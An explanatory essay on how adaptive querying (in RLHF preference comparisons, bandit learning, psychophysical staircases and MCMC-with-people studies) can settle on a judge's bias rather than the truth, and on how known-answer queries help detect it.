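# Can adaptively chosen oversight queries lock in a biased consensus?

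## What adaptive querying is, and two ways it can settle on a wrong answer

Adaptive querying is a way of learning from someone's judgements in which each new question depends on the answers to earlier ones. An optician does this when she shows a patient two lenses, asks which is sharper, and uses the answer to pick the next pair. Exam boards, online shops and the companies that train language models do it on a larger scale because it requires far fewer questions. But early answers influence which questions come later, so an early mistake can prevent the questions that would expose it from being asked. When does such a procedure settle on the answerer's errors instead of the truth, and is the choice of questions the cause?

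Suppose a developer has 100 draft answers to one medical question and wants to find the best one. A doctor reads two drafts at a time and says which is better. There are 4,950 possible pairs, more than a doctor would agree to judge, so the developer starts with a few random pairs and then matches drafts with similar win-loss records. After a few hundred comparisons, one draft ranks first.

The doctor is the *judge*, the person or model whose answers the procedure collects. A judge whose answers train or check an AI system is an *overseer*. Each pair she reads is a *query*. Matching drafts by their records is *adaptive selection*, because the choice of the next query depends on earlier answers. The *target* is what the developer wants, here the medical quality of the drafts.

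The judge's answers can differ from the target because they come from her *response function*, the probability of each answer to each possible query, which depends on quality and on whatever else influences her. If she favors long answers, she will pick a long mediocre draft over a short good one more often than she should, and she will keep doing so when asked again. This is *bias*, a systematic gap between the judge's answers and the target that persists over repeated queries, whereas noise, such as misreading a word when tired, averages out.

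*Lock-in* occurs when more queries under the same rule no longer move the result towards the target. A *biased consensus* is a stable result that differs from the target but that the collected judgements appear to support. In that case, an outsider who checked the doctor's answers against the final ranking would find that they agree, and might well be reassured.

### Why anyone selects queries at all

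To turn a heap of comparisons into a ranking, many procedures fit the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item one number, its strength $s$, and sets the probability that item A beats item B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

In other words, the log-odds that A wins equal the difference in strength. If A has strength 1.85 and B has strength 1, the difference is 0.85, $e^{-0.85}$ is about 0.43, and A wins 1/1.43, or 70%, of the time. Adding ten to every strength would not change this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons reveal only differences. It surveys the method it is named after (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained using the reward model's scores.

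Some comparisons are far more informative than others. Fisher information is the standard measure of how much one observation narrows the estimate of an unknown number. For the strength gap between A and B in the Bradley-Terry model, it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that A wins. An even match scores 0.25 and a 70–30 match 0.21. A 99–1 match scores 0.0099, so about 25 of those provide as much information as one even match. Liu and colleagues give the corresponding formula for reward models, which multiplies $p(1-p)$ by a term for how much the two answers differ in the features the model uses. The best query is therefore a pair of answers that differ a lot but that the judge is about equally likely to prefer. Because human labels are expensive, this is a good reason not to choose pairs at random.

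However, the formula measures information about the strength gap, which is a property of the judge's response function, and the formula does not include the target.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a judge's choice as $\eta + \beta\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value the judge would see after thinking everything through, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a lean towards whichever answer comes first. When $\eta$ is zero, a small difference of 0.2 under full attention ($\beta = 1$) gives log-odds of 0.2, so the judge picks the better answer 55% of the time. A large difference of 2 that judges barely notice ($\beta = 0.1$) also gives 55%. A rule that selects near-even pairs will therefore pick both pairs that are hard because the answers are close and pairs that are hard because the flaw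 is hidden, and the judge's choices alone can't be used to tell them apart. Xing writes that active selection "cannot substitute for attention it does not change".

### Two worlds that no query can tell apart

That problem has a stark minimal version with just two items.

| | Truly better item | Judge picks the better item | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A | 70% of the time | 70% |
| World 2 | B | 30% of the time | 70% |

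In world 2 the judge picks B, the better item, 30% of the time, so A wins 70% of the time. For any selection rule, the probability of a given record of questions and answers is a product of two factors per step, the chance that the rule picks that query given the record so far and the chance that the judge gives that answer. The first factor is the same in both worlds because the rule depends only on the record. The second is the same because A wins 70% of the time in both. So every possible record is equally likely in both worlds.

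Therefore, a method that concludes "A is better" in 95% of runs in world 1 also does so in 95% of runs in world 2, where that conclusion is wrong. The method's error rates in the two worlds always add up to 100%. A million queries would measure A's winning rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but they would not help determine whether A is better.

World 1 is often a good bet, since a judge who is right only 30% of the time would be strange, but the reason for making that bet comes from outside the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) reached this conclusion in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how wants become actions, mistakes included). Every such pair has a mirror image, with the opposite wants and a planner that gets everything backwards,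 which produces the same behaviour. The mirror image is also about as simple as the original, so a preference for simple explanations can't decide between them, and some further assumption is needed.

A judge who is right only 30% of the time is plausible when the comparison is narrow enough. For example, a doctor who is excellent overall can still choose wrongly most of the time when the longer, smoother draft contains a subtle error.

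*Known-answer queries*, whose right answers are known independently of the judge, do break the tie. If we put 21 of them to the judge, and bet on world 1 when she gets most of them right and on world 2 otherwise, we get the direction right about 97% of the time. This assumes that her bias works the same way on the known pairs as on the unknown ones, which may not be true.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for an observer who sees only the choices of a user learning by trial and error. Suppose an option succeeds 90% of the time, but the user recognizes only three quarters of the successes and mistakes a quarter of the failures for successes. To this user, the option appears to succeed 70% of the time. If the same distortion applies to every option, the user's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user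 for whom the distorted success rates are the true ones. The observer can't tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

The observer can then interfere by deliberately making an option fail several times in a row. This can expose confirmation bias, where a user discounts failures more heavily the more confident they already are. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. The method can't identify a user who misses some successes but never misreads a failure, because that user sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. An intervention helps only if the two explanations predict different responses to it.

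A learner who knows which questions the judges are biased on must also know the direction of the bias to find the right answer. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper on RLHF, uses a related pair of worlds to argue that a majority vote on those questions is enough, but this fails on the paper's own definitions. The label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, but the better action also swaps between the worlds. The same action therefore wins with probability ½ + ε in both, so the vote can't distinguish the worlds. The proof counts how often the labels are correct, which the learner cannot see.

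### An honest judge and a rule that gives up too soon

The next example has no bias. A developer knows from long use that an old tool solves a task 50% of the time. A new tool solves it 60% of the time, but nobody knows that yet. After each attempt, a judge truthfully reports whether the tool worked. The developer tries the new tool once and from then on always uses whichever tool has the better record.

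The first attempt fails with probability 40%. The new tool's record is then zero out of one, the old tool's is 50%, and the developer goes back to the old tool. The new tool's record can change only if someone uses it, so nobody ever finds out that it is better. A single true answer has led the developer to use the worse tool permanently.

And 40% is only the floor, because the new tool can also succeed at first and hit a bad patch later. Let $x$ be the chance that its failures ever outnumber its successes. Either the first attempt fails, or it succeeds and the tool then has to lose two steps of ground, each with chance $x$:

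$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2.$$

The relevant solution is $x = 2/3$, assuming the developer keeps using the new tool when its success rate is exactly 50%. If the developer chooses the old tool in a tie, the chance of dropping the better one rises to 80%. If the developer instead split 200 attempts evenly between the tools, the new one would have less than a 3% chance of failing to beat 50%.

Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and they call the developer's rule "greedy". *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the textbook case, with two unknown options, each tried once. If the better option fails and the worse one succeeds, the greedy rule chooses the worse one forever, because its success rate stays above zero while the better option's stays at zero. More initial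 trials make this failure rarer but don't rule it out. The paper also models users who each make several choices in a row, which gives them a selfish reason to experiment a little. In that model, the failure still happens with positive probability, however many choices each user makes.

Greedy rules can still do nearly as well as possible when circumstances vary enough from round to round that the best-looking option keeps changing, because the rule then tries every option even though it isn't designed to explore.

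Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied this problem for a firm that must learn about its demand curve from sales. The American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005* summarizes the result: the firm experiments optimally and may still end up at the "wrong" price without ever learning of its mistake. So a learner can make this mistake without using a crude rule like the developer's. Another trial of a disappointing option costs money now and pays off later, if at all, so a firm that values later money less will at some point rationally stop trying it. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, note that with independent options and any discounting of the future, there is always some chance of settling on the worse option. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*,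 showed that under general conditions a learner's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth.

This is usually called "incomplete learning", a term that Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, trace to a 1984 paper by McLennan. In their simple example, a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. The two lines cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance. If the seller gives the second line a probability of two thirds, the average of the two lines, weighted by probability, is $1 - 0.5p$. The price that earns the most on that average is exactly 1, so the seller charges 1. Whether or not the customer buys, the outcome was equally likely on either line, so the seller's belief stays at two thirds and the next price is 1 again. The best price is actually 0.78 if the first line is correct and 1.33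 if the second is, and a few sales at almost any other price would begin to show which.

Every customer here responds truthfully, yet the seller, like someone facing the two worlds of A and B, can't tell which of two explanations is right. Almost any price would separate the seller's two explanations, whereas no available query could do so for A and B, but the selection rule has settled on a price that doesn't. Harrison and colleagues show that a pricing rule which keeps a minimum distance from such uninformative prices finds the right demand curve exponentially fast.

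When a procedure settles on a wrong answer, rerunning it with the same judge and number of queries, but with the queries chosen at random, helps show whether the selection rule caused the error. If the answer is still wrong, as it would be in world 2, a better selection rule will not fix it, and someone has to discover the bias from outside the procedure. If the answer is now right, as it nearly always would be with the two tools, the selection rule caused the error. In some cases the judge and the rule both contribute, because earlier answers can sway a judge and a rule can select exactly the pairs that the judge gets wrong. The difference between the random and adaptive results then measures how much harm the rule added.

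## Measuring a sensory threshold with a staircase

Hearing and vision researchers often measure a person's threshold, the weakest stimulus the person detects a set share of the time. The person is the judge, each stimulus is a query, and the target is the person's sensitivity. Researchers use both adaptive rules and lists of stimuli fixed in advance, so we can check whether a wrong estimate goes away when the queries no longer depend on earlier answers.

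### How a staircase finds its level

Suppose a listener is played a series of faint tones and says after each one whether she heard it. In the simplest staircase, the tone gets one step quieter after every yes and one step louder after every no. If the first tone is at 40 decibels and the step is 2 decibels, she might say yes at 40, 38 and 36 and no at 34, so the next tone is at 36 again. From then on the level moves up and down around the same few values.

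The level hovers around the point where she says yes half the time, because steps up and down are equally likely there. At a level where she says yes 80% of the time, the next step is down four times out of five, so the level tends to fall. If she says yes only 20% of the time, it tends to rise.

Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, described how to aim at other points. The most popular variant is the 2-down/1-up rule, which lowers the level only after two yeses in a row and raises it after any no. Let $p$ be the chance of a yes at the current level. The next move is down if she says yes twice, which has probability $p^2$. It is up if she says no at once, or yes and then no, which together have probability $1-p^2$. The level therefore falls when $p^2$ is above one half and rises when it is below, and it settles where

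$$p^2 = 0.5, \qquad p = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707.$$

Requiring three yeses in a row instead gives $p^3 = 0.5$, so $p$ is about 79.4%. To get a threshold, the researcher usually waits until the level has changed direction several times, then averages the turning points.

In the alternative, the method of constant stimuli, the researcher picks several levels in advance, presents them in random order, and fits a curve to the share of yes answers at each level. Many of these trials use tones too loud or too faint to reveal much about the threshold, whereas nearly all of a staircase's trials are close to it.

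The only essential assumption in Levitt's derivation is that the chance of a listener saying yes rises with the sound level over the range tested. The derivation still applies if she sometimes says yes when she hears nothing.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

Two people with equally good hearing can differ in how sure they need to be before they say yes. Signal detection theory separates how well people hear from how sure they need to be. In the theory, every trial gives the observer some internal evidence, which varies randomly even when the stimulus is the same. On blank trials, with no signal, the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A signal shifts the mean up to $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well the observer can tell that signal from nothing. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a *criterion*, $k$.

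A yes to a real signal is a *hit* and a yes to a blank is a *false alarm*. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, then

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - k), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-k).$$

A staircase that presents a signal on every trial only ever measures the hit rate. The 2-down/1-up rule settles where the hit rate is 70.7%, and $\Phi(0.545)$ is 0.707, so it settles where $d' - k = 0.545$, or

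$$d' = k + 0.545.$$

Suppose two observers are equally sensitive, so that any given signal produces the same $d'$ in both, but one has a lenient criterion of 0.5 and the other a strict criterion of 1.5. The lenient observer's staircase settles on a signal with a $d'$ of 1.05, and the strict observer's settles on one with a $d'$ of 2.05. If $d'$ grows in proportion to signal strength, the strict observer's measured threshold is nearly twice as high, even though both see or hear equally well.

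More trials would lock in the strict observer's result, bringing it closer to 2.05 instead of correcting it. The record would show no problem, with about 71% yeses at the reported threshold. As with the two worlds of the previous section, a yes rate of 70.7% fits a sensitive, strict observer and a less sensitive, lenient one equally well.

Blank trials would tell the two observers apart, because the lenient observer has a false-alarm rate of 31% and the strict one a rate of 7%. In 50 blank trials, the lenient observer would say yes about 15 times and the strict one about three times. Perception researchers call these *catch trials*, and they are known-answer queries because the researcher knows there was nothing to detect. The researcher can then convert each observer's hit rate and false-alarm rate back to the evidence scale and subtract one from the other, which cancels out the criterion.

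### An experiment with blank trials

Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, tested how much the missing blanks matter in practice. They analyzed data from 69 of 74 participants, excluding four with average accuracy above 95% and one with average accuracy below 50%. On each trial a checkerboard appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed one key if they saw gray circles in it and another if they did not.

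Everyone went through four methods of finding a threshold, with 200 trials each and in random order:

- The classic staircase used the 2-down/1-up rule and showed circles on every trial.
- The classic method of constant stimuli used seven fixed contrasts, and the researchers read the threshold off a fitted curve at 70% yeses.
- The new staircase, which the paper calls "bias-free", used blocks of ten trials, five with circles and five blank.
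- The new method of constant stimuli replaced the faintest contrast with 100 blanks.

After each block, the new staircase computes balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of blanks that the participant correctly rejected. If balanced accuracy is exactly 70%, the contrast stays the same. The contrast falls by one unit if accuracy is above 70% and by four if it is 90% or more. It rises by one unit if accuracy is below 70% and by four if it is 50% or less.

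Participants then did 100 more trials at each of their four thresholds, and half of the trials were blank. The goal was again a balanced accuracy of 70%. Contrast is in RGB units, a scale of screen brightness. Larger numbers here mean the circles are easier to see.

| Method | Threshold (RGB units) | Hits in test | False alarms in test | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic staircase | 44 | 77% | 8% | 84% |
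| Classic constant stimuli | 40 | 81% | 11% | 85% |
| New staircase, with blanks | 33 | 52% | 11% | 71% |
| New constant stimuli, with blanks | 39 | 78% | 12% | 84% |

Only the new staircase came close to the goal of 70%. The classic staircase set thresholds so high that 49% of participants scored at least 90% in the test. With the new staircase, 7% scored that high and another 7% performed at chance. A separate group of 25 people took the new staircase twice. Their average threshold hardly changed, from 36.1 to 36.3 units, and thresholds from the two sessions correlated at 0.78. When the researchers set the goal at 90%, another 46 people reached 90.4%.

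Unlike the classic staircase, the new one also works in blocks. To check whether this explained the different results, Tarasi and colleagues ran 25 people through a staircase with the same blocks and adjustments but with circles on every trial, so that "accuracy" was just the hit rate. These participants scored 79.5% in the test, still well above 70%. The paper treats their average threshold of 39.8 units as equal to the classic staircase's 44, although the statistics fall just short of its own cutoff for evidence that two results are the same.

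An inflated threshold can lead to false conclusions about people. Some studies set the stimulus at each person's own threshold and then sort participants into good and bad performers. Tarasi and colleagues point out that a strict observer in such a study gets a stronger stimulus, finds the test easy, and is classed as a good performer despite having only average eyesight.

### How much of the gap comes from the goal

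According to the paper, participants' caution lowered their hit rates and raised the classic thresholds. They were cautious, saying yes to only about one blank in ten. But much of the gap between 84% and 70% follows from arithmetic, because the classic staircase and the test had different goals.

The classic staircase aims at a hit rate of 70.7%. An observer with that hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a balanced accuracy of

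$$\frac{70.7\% + 90\%}{2} \approx 80\%.$$

So even a classic staircase that worked perfectly would miss the 70% accuracy goal by ten points. The two goals coincide only for someone who says yes to about 31% of blanks, like the lenient observer above. The classic staircase did roughly what it was designed to do, since participants' hit rate was 69% while it was running. In the control with blocks, the goal of 70% hits and a false-alarm rate of 10% imply 80% accuracy, and participants scored 79.5%.

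The remaining points, about four of the classic staircase's 14 excess points, arise because its hit rate rose from 69% during measurement to 77% in the test. Practice doesn't obviously explain this rise, because the new staircase's hit rate fell slightly between the same two stages, from 57% to 52%.

The new staircase's goal of 70% balanced accuracy makes its result less sensitive to the observer's criterion. The lenient observer reaches that goal at a $d'$ of 1.05, as before. The strict observer, who correctly rejects 93% of blanks, needs a hit rate of only 47%, which takes a $d'$ of 1.42 instead of 2.05. For these two equally sensitive people, the difference in required $d'$ shrinks from 1.00 to 0.37.

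Some bias remains, however, so "bias-free" is too strong. In the paper's simulation, the new staircase was off by only 0.16 units for cautious observers, but all the simulated observers had the same balanced accuracy, which is what that staircase targets. The paper also gives 1.46 as the $d'$ to expect at 70% accuracy. This is an average over 13 combinations of hits and false alarms, from extremely cautious to extremely lenient, and an observer with no bias toward either answer would need only 1.05.

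Adaptive selection does not seem to have caused the error, because the classic method of constant stimuli missed the goal by as much as the classic staircase did. Its contrasts were fixed in advance and presented in random order, yet its thresholds led to 85% accuracy in the test. Both methods had the same gap in their queries, since neither ever presented a blank. Levitt warned that "no amount of statistical manipulation can overcome the effects of bad placing of observations", and leaving out blanks entirely is an extreme case of bad placing.

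Adding blanks to the constant stimuli did not fix the problem either, because the analysis made almost no use of them. The curve-fitting program treated the blanks as one more point at the bottom of the curve, and the threshold was still the contrast at which the curve reached 70%. Tarasi and colleagues report that a larger share of blanks made no difference. A known-answer query, such as a blank, helps only if its answer can change the result. The existing data could have been used to calculate $d'$ at each contrast, by subtracting the converted false-alarm rate from the converted hit rate.

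*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes an adaptive method that estimates three unknowns: the contrast at which $d'$ equals 1, how steeply $d'$ rises with contrast, and the criterion. Before each trial, a program calculates how much uncertainty about all three would remain, on average, after each possible stimulus, and presents the stimulus that would leave the least. Because the criterion is among the unknowns, the program presents some nearly invisible stimuli as well as ones near the threshold.

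Three simulated observers had the same true threshold but false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. For the most lenient observer, the first estimates were too low, because yes responses to faint stimuli looked like good eyesight. The program then presented more very faint stimuli, which revealed the false alarms. After 25 trials, the average error was below about 12% for all three observers. The simulated observers behaved exactly as the theory assumes, and real people may not. But the thresholds measured for four real observers agreed closely with those from the method of constant stimuli.

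Lesmes and colleagues accounted for decision bias in estimating a threshold eleven years before Tarasi and colleagues, who call their own method the first to do so. Fioravanti, Braun and colleagues (2021) also preceded them, testing another bias-corrected adaptive method in simulations in *A new adaptive procedure for estimating perceptual thresholds*. In this case, then, the classic methods erred because they left out a kind of query, and an adaptive rule that included it found the right threshold.

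Many laboratories avoid the problem with a *forced-choice* task, in which each trial has two intervals, only one contains the signal, and the observer says which. Reluctance to say yes no longer matters, and every trial is a known-answer query because the researcher knows where the signal was. But Lesmes and colleagues note that, for the same number of trials, forced-choice thresholds vary two to four times as much as yes/no ones. Observers can also favour one interval, which makes them look more sensitive when the signal is in that interval and less sensitive when it is in the other.

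### Lapses of attention

An observer who is not paying attention answers at random, however strong the signal. In a staircase, such a lapse also changes later queries, because a wrong answer on an easy trial makes the next trials even easier. Lapses early in a short run do the most harm, because few trials remain for the staircase to return to the threshold.

Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, simulated a forced-choice staircase with the 2-down/1-up rule. The true threshold was 10, and each run started at three times that level and ended after 20 changes of direction, or about 67 trials. The average estimate was 14.1 with no lapses, 15.3 when the observer lapsed on 5% of trials, and 16.5 at 10%.

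Most of this overestimate is not lock-in. Without lapses, the average fell from 14.1 to 10.6 when the runs continued for 100 changes of direction, so the short runs had largely just stopped too soon after a high start. Lapses do leave a permanent error, but a small one. If the observer guesses on 10% of trials and is right on half of those, the staircase settles where

$$0.9\,p + 0.05 = 0.707,$$

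which gives $p = 0.73$. The reported threshold is then the level at which an attentive observer would be right 73% of the time instead of 70.7%.

Small errors of this kind can still mislead when two groups differ in attention. Witton and colleagues simulated people who all had the same true threshold. Groups of 45 were large enough to produce a spurious difference between people who never lapsed and people who lapsed on 5% of trials. With a lapse rate of 10%, groups of 15 were enough. A researcher comparing children with and without dyslexia could easily mistake the effect of lapses for a difference in hearing.

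Researchers can estimate the lapse rate with another kind of catch trial, in which the signal is so strong that any attentive observer would answer correctly. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) asked 70 children and 19 adults which of two patterns of dots was moving faster, using three methods that each included 16 of these easy trials. Children aged six and seven made more errors on them than older children, who made more than adults.

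They then simulated an observer whose true threshold was a speed difference of 0.97 degrees per second between the patterns, and raised the lapse rate from 0 to 25%. With a curve fitted to all the answers, the staircase's estimate rose by 0.18 and that of QUEST, an adaptive method that tests near its current best estimate, rose by 0.19. The estimate from constant stimuli, which fixes the queries in advance, rose more, by 0.26.

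The analysis mattered much more. At a lapse rate of 40%, QUEST's own estimate at the end of a run was 2.57 degrees per second higher than the estimate from a curve fitted to the same answers. Manning and colleagues found that fitting a curve reduced the error even when they assumed a lapse rate of zero or left out the catch trials. An early lapse that leads to badly placed queries can therefore do limited harm if the later analysis uses every answer and not just the run's endpoint.

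Witton and colleagues describe a weakness of easy catch trials. A loud tone in a long series of barely audible ones stands out and may wake up a listener who was drifting off, in which case the catch trials underestimate how often she lapses on the other trials.

### Observers who notice the pattern

A staircase can also influence the judge. Cornsweet (1962), in *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics*, observed that people soon work out how their answers affect the next stimulus. After saying no four times in a row, an observer knows that the signal has been getting stronger and may be more willing to say yes. An observer who wanted to cheat could do so with her eyes shut by alternating between yes and no. The level would hover wherever she started alternating, and the record would look like a real threshold. Cornsweet worried that an honest observer could also steer the result without meaning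 to, especially if she knows what the study is meant to find.

Unlike the missing blanks, this error comes from adaptive selection. When constant stimuli are presented in random order, participants cannot use their earlier answers to predict the next stimulus.

Cornsweet's remedy was to run two staircases at once, starting at different levels, and to choose at random which one supplies each trial. Each answer affects only the staircase that supplied the stimulus, and the observer does not know which one that was. If she ignores the stimulus, both levels wander up and down, so if they come together and stay there, she must be responding to it. The method is still adaptive and keeps nearly all of its trials close to the threshold.

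Levitt suggested using the same idea to measure how much earlier answers influence later ones. One staircase would supply every trial that follows a yes, and the other every trial that follows a no. If earlier answers have no influence, both staircases should settle at the same level. For one listener trying to detect a faint tone, the data implied that the staircases would settle about one decibel apart, because she was more likely to say yes right after saying yes.

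But interleaving does not correct for the criterion. Both of the strict observer's staircases would settle on a signal with a $d'$ of 2.05. Their agreement would be good evidence that she was responding to the signal, but the researcher would still not know how readily she says yes when there is no signal.

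## Comparisons that sample the judge's own beliefs

The strict observer's staircase was misleading because it mixed her caution with the sensitivity the researcher wanted to measure. But psychologists often want to know what a judge believes, mistakes included, and they have designed adaptive procedures that provably find it. If someone uses these methods to learn about the world instead, the same proofs imply that the procedures will settle on the judge's beliefs even where those are wrong.

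### A chain of comparisons

Suppose a psychologist wants to know what people think giraffes look like. Asking about random stick figures would be inefficient, because hardly any of them resemble a giraffe. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, proposed using the judge's earlier choices to pick the figures. The judge sees two figures and says which is the giraffe. The computer keeps the winner, makes a randomly changed copy of it, and asks the judge to choose between the two. This repeats for hundreds of rounds. The sequence of winners is a Markov chain, meaning that the next winner depends only on the current one.

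Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the judge gives to figure $x$ as an example of a giraffe. The method assumes that she picks the new figure $x'$ over the current figure $x$ with probability

$$\frac{p(x')}{p(x)+p(x')}.$$

If the judge thinks $x'$ is three times as probable as $x$, she picks $x'$ three times out of four. Psychologists call this probability matching.

To see where the chain ends up, imagine that it already visits every figure in proportion to $p$. Let $q$ be the chance that the computer proposes $x'$ when the current figure is $x$, and assume that it is equally likely to propose $x$ when the current figure is $x'$. Moves from $x$ to $x'$ then happen at the rate

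$$p(x)\,q\,\frac{p(x')}{p(x)+p(x')} = q\,\frac{p(x)\,p(x')}{p(x)+p(x')}.$$

Swapping $x$ and $x'$ doesn't change the right-hand side, so moves in the opposite direction are equally frequent. This property, called detailed balance, keeps the proportions the same because the moves between every two figures cancel out. If the chain can get from any figure to any other, it will approach these proportions from any starting point.

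Now take just two items. A doctor believes that a certain rash is three times as likely to come from an allergy (A) as from an infection (B). When the current item is A, she switches to B 25% of the time, and when it is B, she switches to A 75% of the time. If the chain spends a share $\pi$ of its time on A, the moves balance when

$$0.25\,\pi = 0.75\,(1-\pi),$$

which gives $\pi = 0.75$. The true causes of the rash appear nowhere in this calculation. Even if 90% of these rashes come from infections, the chain will spend 75% of its time on allergies, and more queries will only make that figure more precise.

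Adaptive selection does not cause this. The choice rule is the Bradley-Terry model with each item's strength equal to the logarithm of $p$. If the psychologist instead chose pairs at random and fitted that model, she would also find that A is three times as probable as B. The chain differs only in wasting fewer queries on items that the judge considers absurd.

People are often more decisive than the rule assumes. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) handle this in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* by raising each $p$ in the rule to a power $\gamma$. The chain then visits items in proportion to $p^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, the doctor's three-to-one belief becomes nine to one, and the chain spends 90% of its time on allergies. The chain still ranks the items as she does but exaggerates her confidence.

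### Fish with a known answer

To test the method on people whose beliefs they knew, Sanborn and colleagues first taught participants to tell "fish farm" fish from "ocean" fish, which differed only in height. Ocean fish could be any height within a range, while farm fish clustered around an average of 3.66 cm for some participants and 4.72 cm for others. The researchers also varied how tightly the farm fish heights clustered.

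Between blocks of training, participants saw pairs of fish and said which came from the farm. Neither did, since one was the current state of a chain and the other was a random variation on it. Each person made the choices for three chains that started at different heights, and the researchers discarded the first 20 of the 80 choices in each chain.

The chains settled close to the average that each group had learned. The same question and procedure therefore gave different answers depending on what the judges had been taught. The heights in the chains varied more than those in training, perhaps because people couldn't see small differences precisely. The analysis covers 40 of 50 participants. Eight of the ten it leaves out had chains that never crossed, so it shows only what happens when the chains converge.

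A further experiment used stick figures with nine adjustable features, such as neck length and tail angle. Eight people each made 999 choices for each of four animals. No animal took up more than about 0.006% of the space of possible figures, so random queries would have been almost useless. For comparison, the same people sorted 1,000 random figures from a narrower range that earlier researchers had used. Another 80 people compared the average animals from the two methods. The chain's giraffe won 99% of the votes, its horse 73% and its dog 69%, but its cat only 25%.

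The narrower range caused much of the problem with the random figures, because only 0.4% of the chain's figures fell inside it. The sorting task also measured something different. A figure can look more like a giraffe than like a cat, dog or horse without looking much like a giraffe.

### When the queries change the judge

The proof requires the judge's beliefs to stay the same. In a pilot study, Sanborn and colleagues gave participants all the training before any of the comparisons. One participant's three chains came together and then drifted as a group, probably because the test fish were changing her idea of a farm fish. The chains could therefore agree without having found the belief she started with. Mixing in more training trials, which are known-answer queries with feedback, seemed to stop the drift.

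Some other departures from the rule are harmless. If the judge sometimes sticks with the current item without thinking, moves in both directions become rarer by the same factor, so they still balance and the chain takes longer to converge. In simulations, a habit of choosing the new item widened the distribution but left its peaks roughly in place.

A chain can also get stuck for a long time. If someone thinks of apples as red or green but nothing in between, a chain that makes small changes to a red apple will rarely reach a green one. Sanborn and colleagues included some large jumps for this reason in an experiment with fruit, but after 667 comparisons per chain they still couldn't tell whether separate clusters reflected people's beliefs or chains that had not yet converged. This error does come from adaptive selection, though larger jumps or more time can fix it.

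### Sliders and stereotypes

Each choice between two items reveals little information. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) instead gave participants a slider that changed one feature of an item while the others stayed fixed. Each participant moved the slider to the best match for a word, and the next slider controlled another feature. For eight words, including "lavender" and "sunset", other people rated the resulting colors as better matches than those produced by choices between two colors. Averaging ten people's slider settings at every step improved the ratings further.

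The researchers also had 293 people in the United States use sliders to adjust computer-generated faces until they looked, for example, "trustworthy" or "intelligent", and averaged five answers per step. A separate group of 179 Americans gave the resulting faces high ratings for the intended trait. These ratings are a good check on whether the method found a shared stereotype. But if the target were actual trustworthiness, the result would be a biased consensus, because the raters probably share the stereotypes of the people who moved the sliders, and averaging answers does not remove a shared bias.

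Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues warn against treating such results as facts about people or using them as training data, unless the purpose is to study stereotypes. They also found that the image generator was itself biased, which may partly explain why so many of the faces were white, since the judges could only choose from what it was able to draw.

### Learning from the previous learner

In *iterated learning*, each person learns from examples the previous person produced, then produces examples for the next. The judge changes at every step, but each query still depends on earlier answers.

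Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where this leads in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Their learners start with a *prior*, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any examples, and use Bayes' rule to update it to a *posterior* after seeing some. All the learners share the same prior, know how hypotheses give rise to examples, and choose a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over successive learners, the chance of a learner holding a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

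The proof is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, $P(h)$. The examples $d$ that this learner produces then have overall probability $P(d)$, and the chance that the next learner chooses $h$ is

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h).$$

The learners' hypotheses come to follow the prior because the first examples enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. Once the hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to do so.

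The result requires that learners can eventually leave any hypothesis they adopt. If there are several hypotheses they can never leave, the starting point influences where the chain ends.

The outcome also changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. In an example from Griffiths and Kalish, two languages apply the same word to different sets of objects but agree on half of all objects. Each learner sees one object and whether the previous speaker used the word for it. Speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. Suppose the prior gives language 1 a 60% chance.

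Learners who sample from their posterior end up speaking language 1 in 60% of cases. The first speaker's influence shrinks by about 60% per generation and is down to 1% after five generations.

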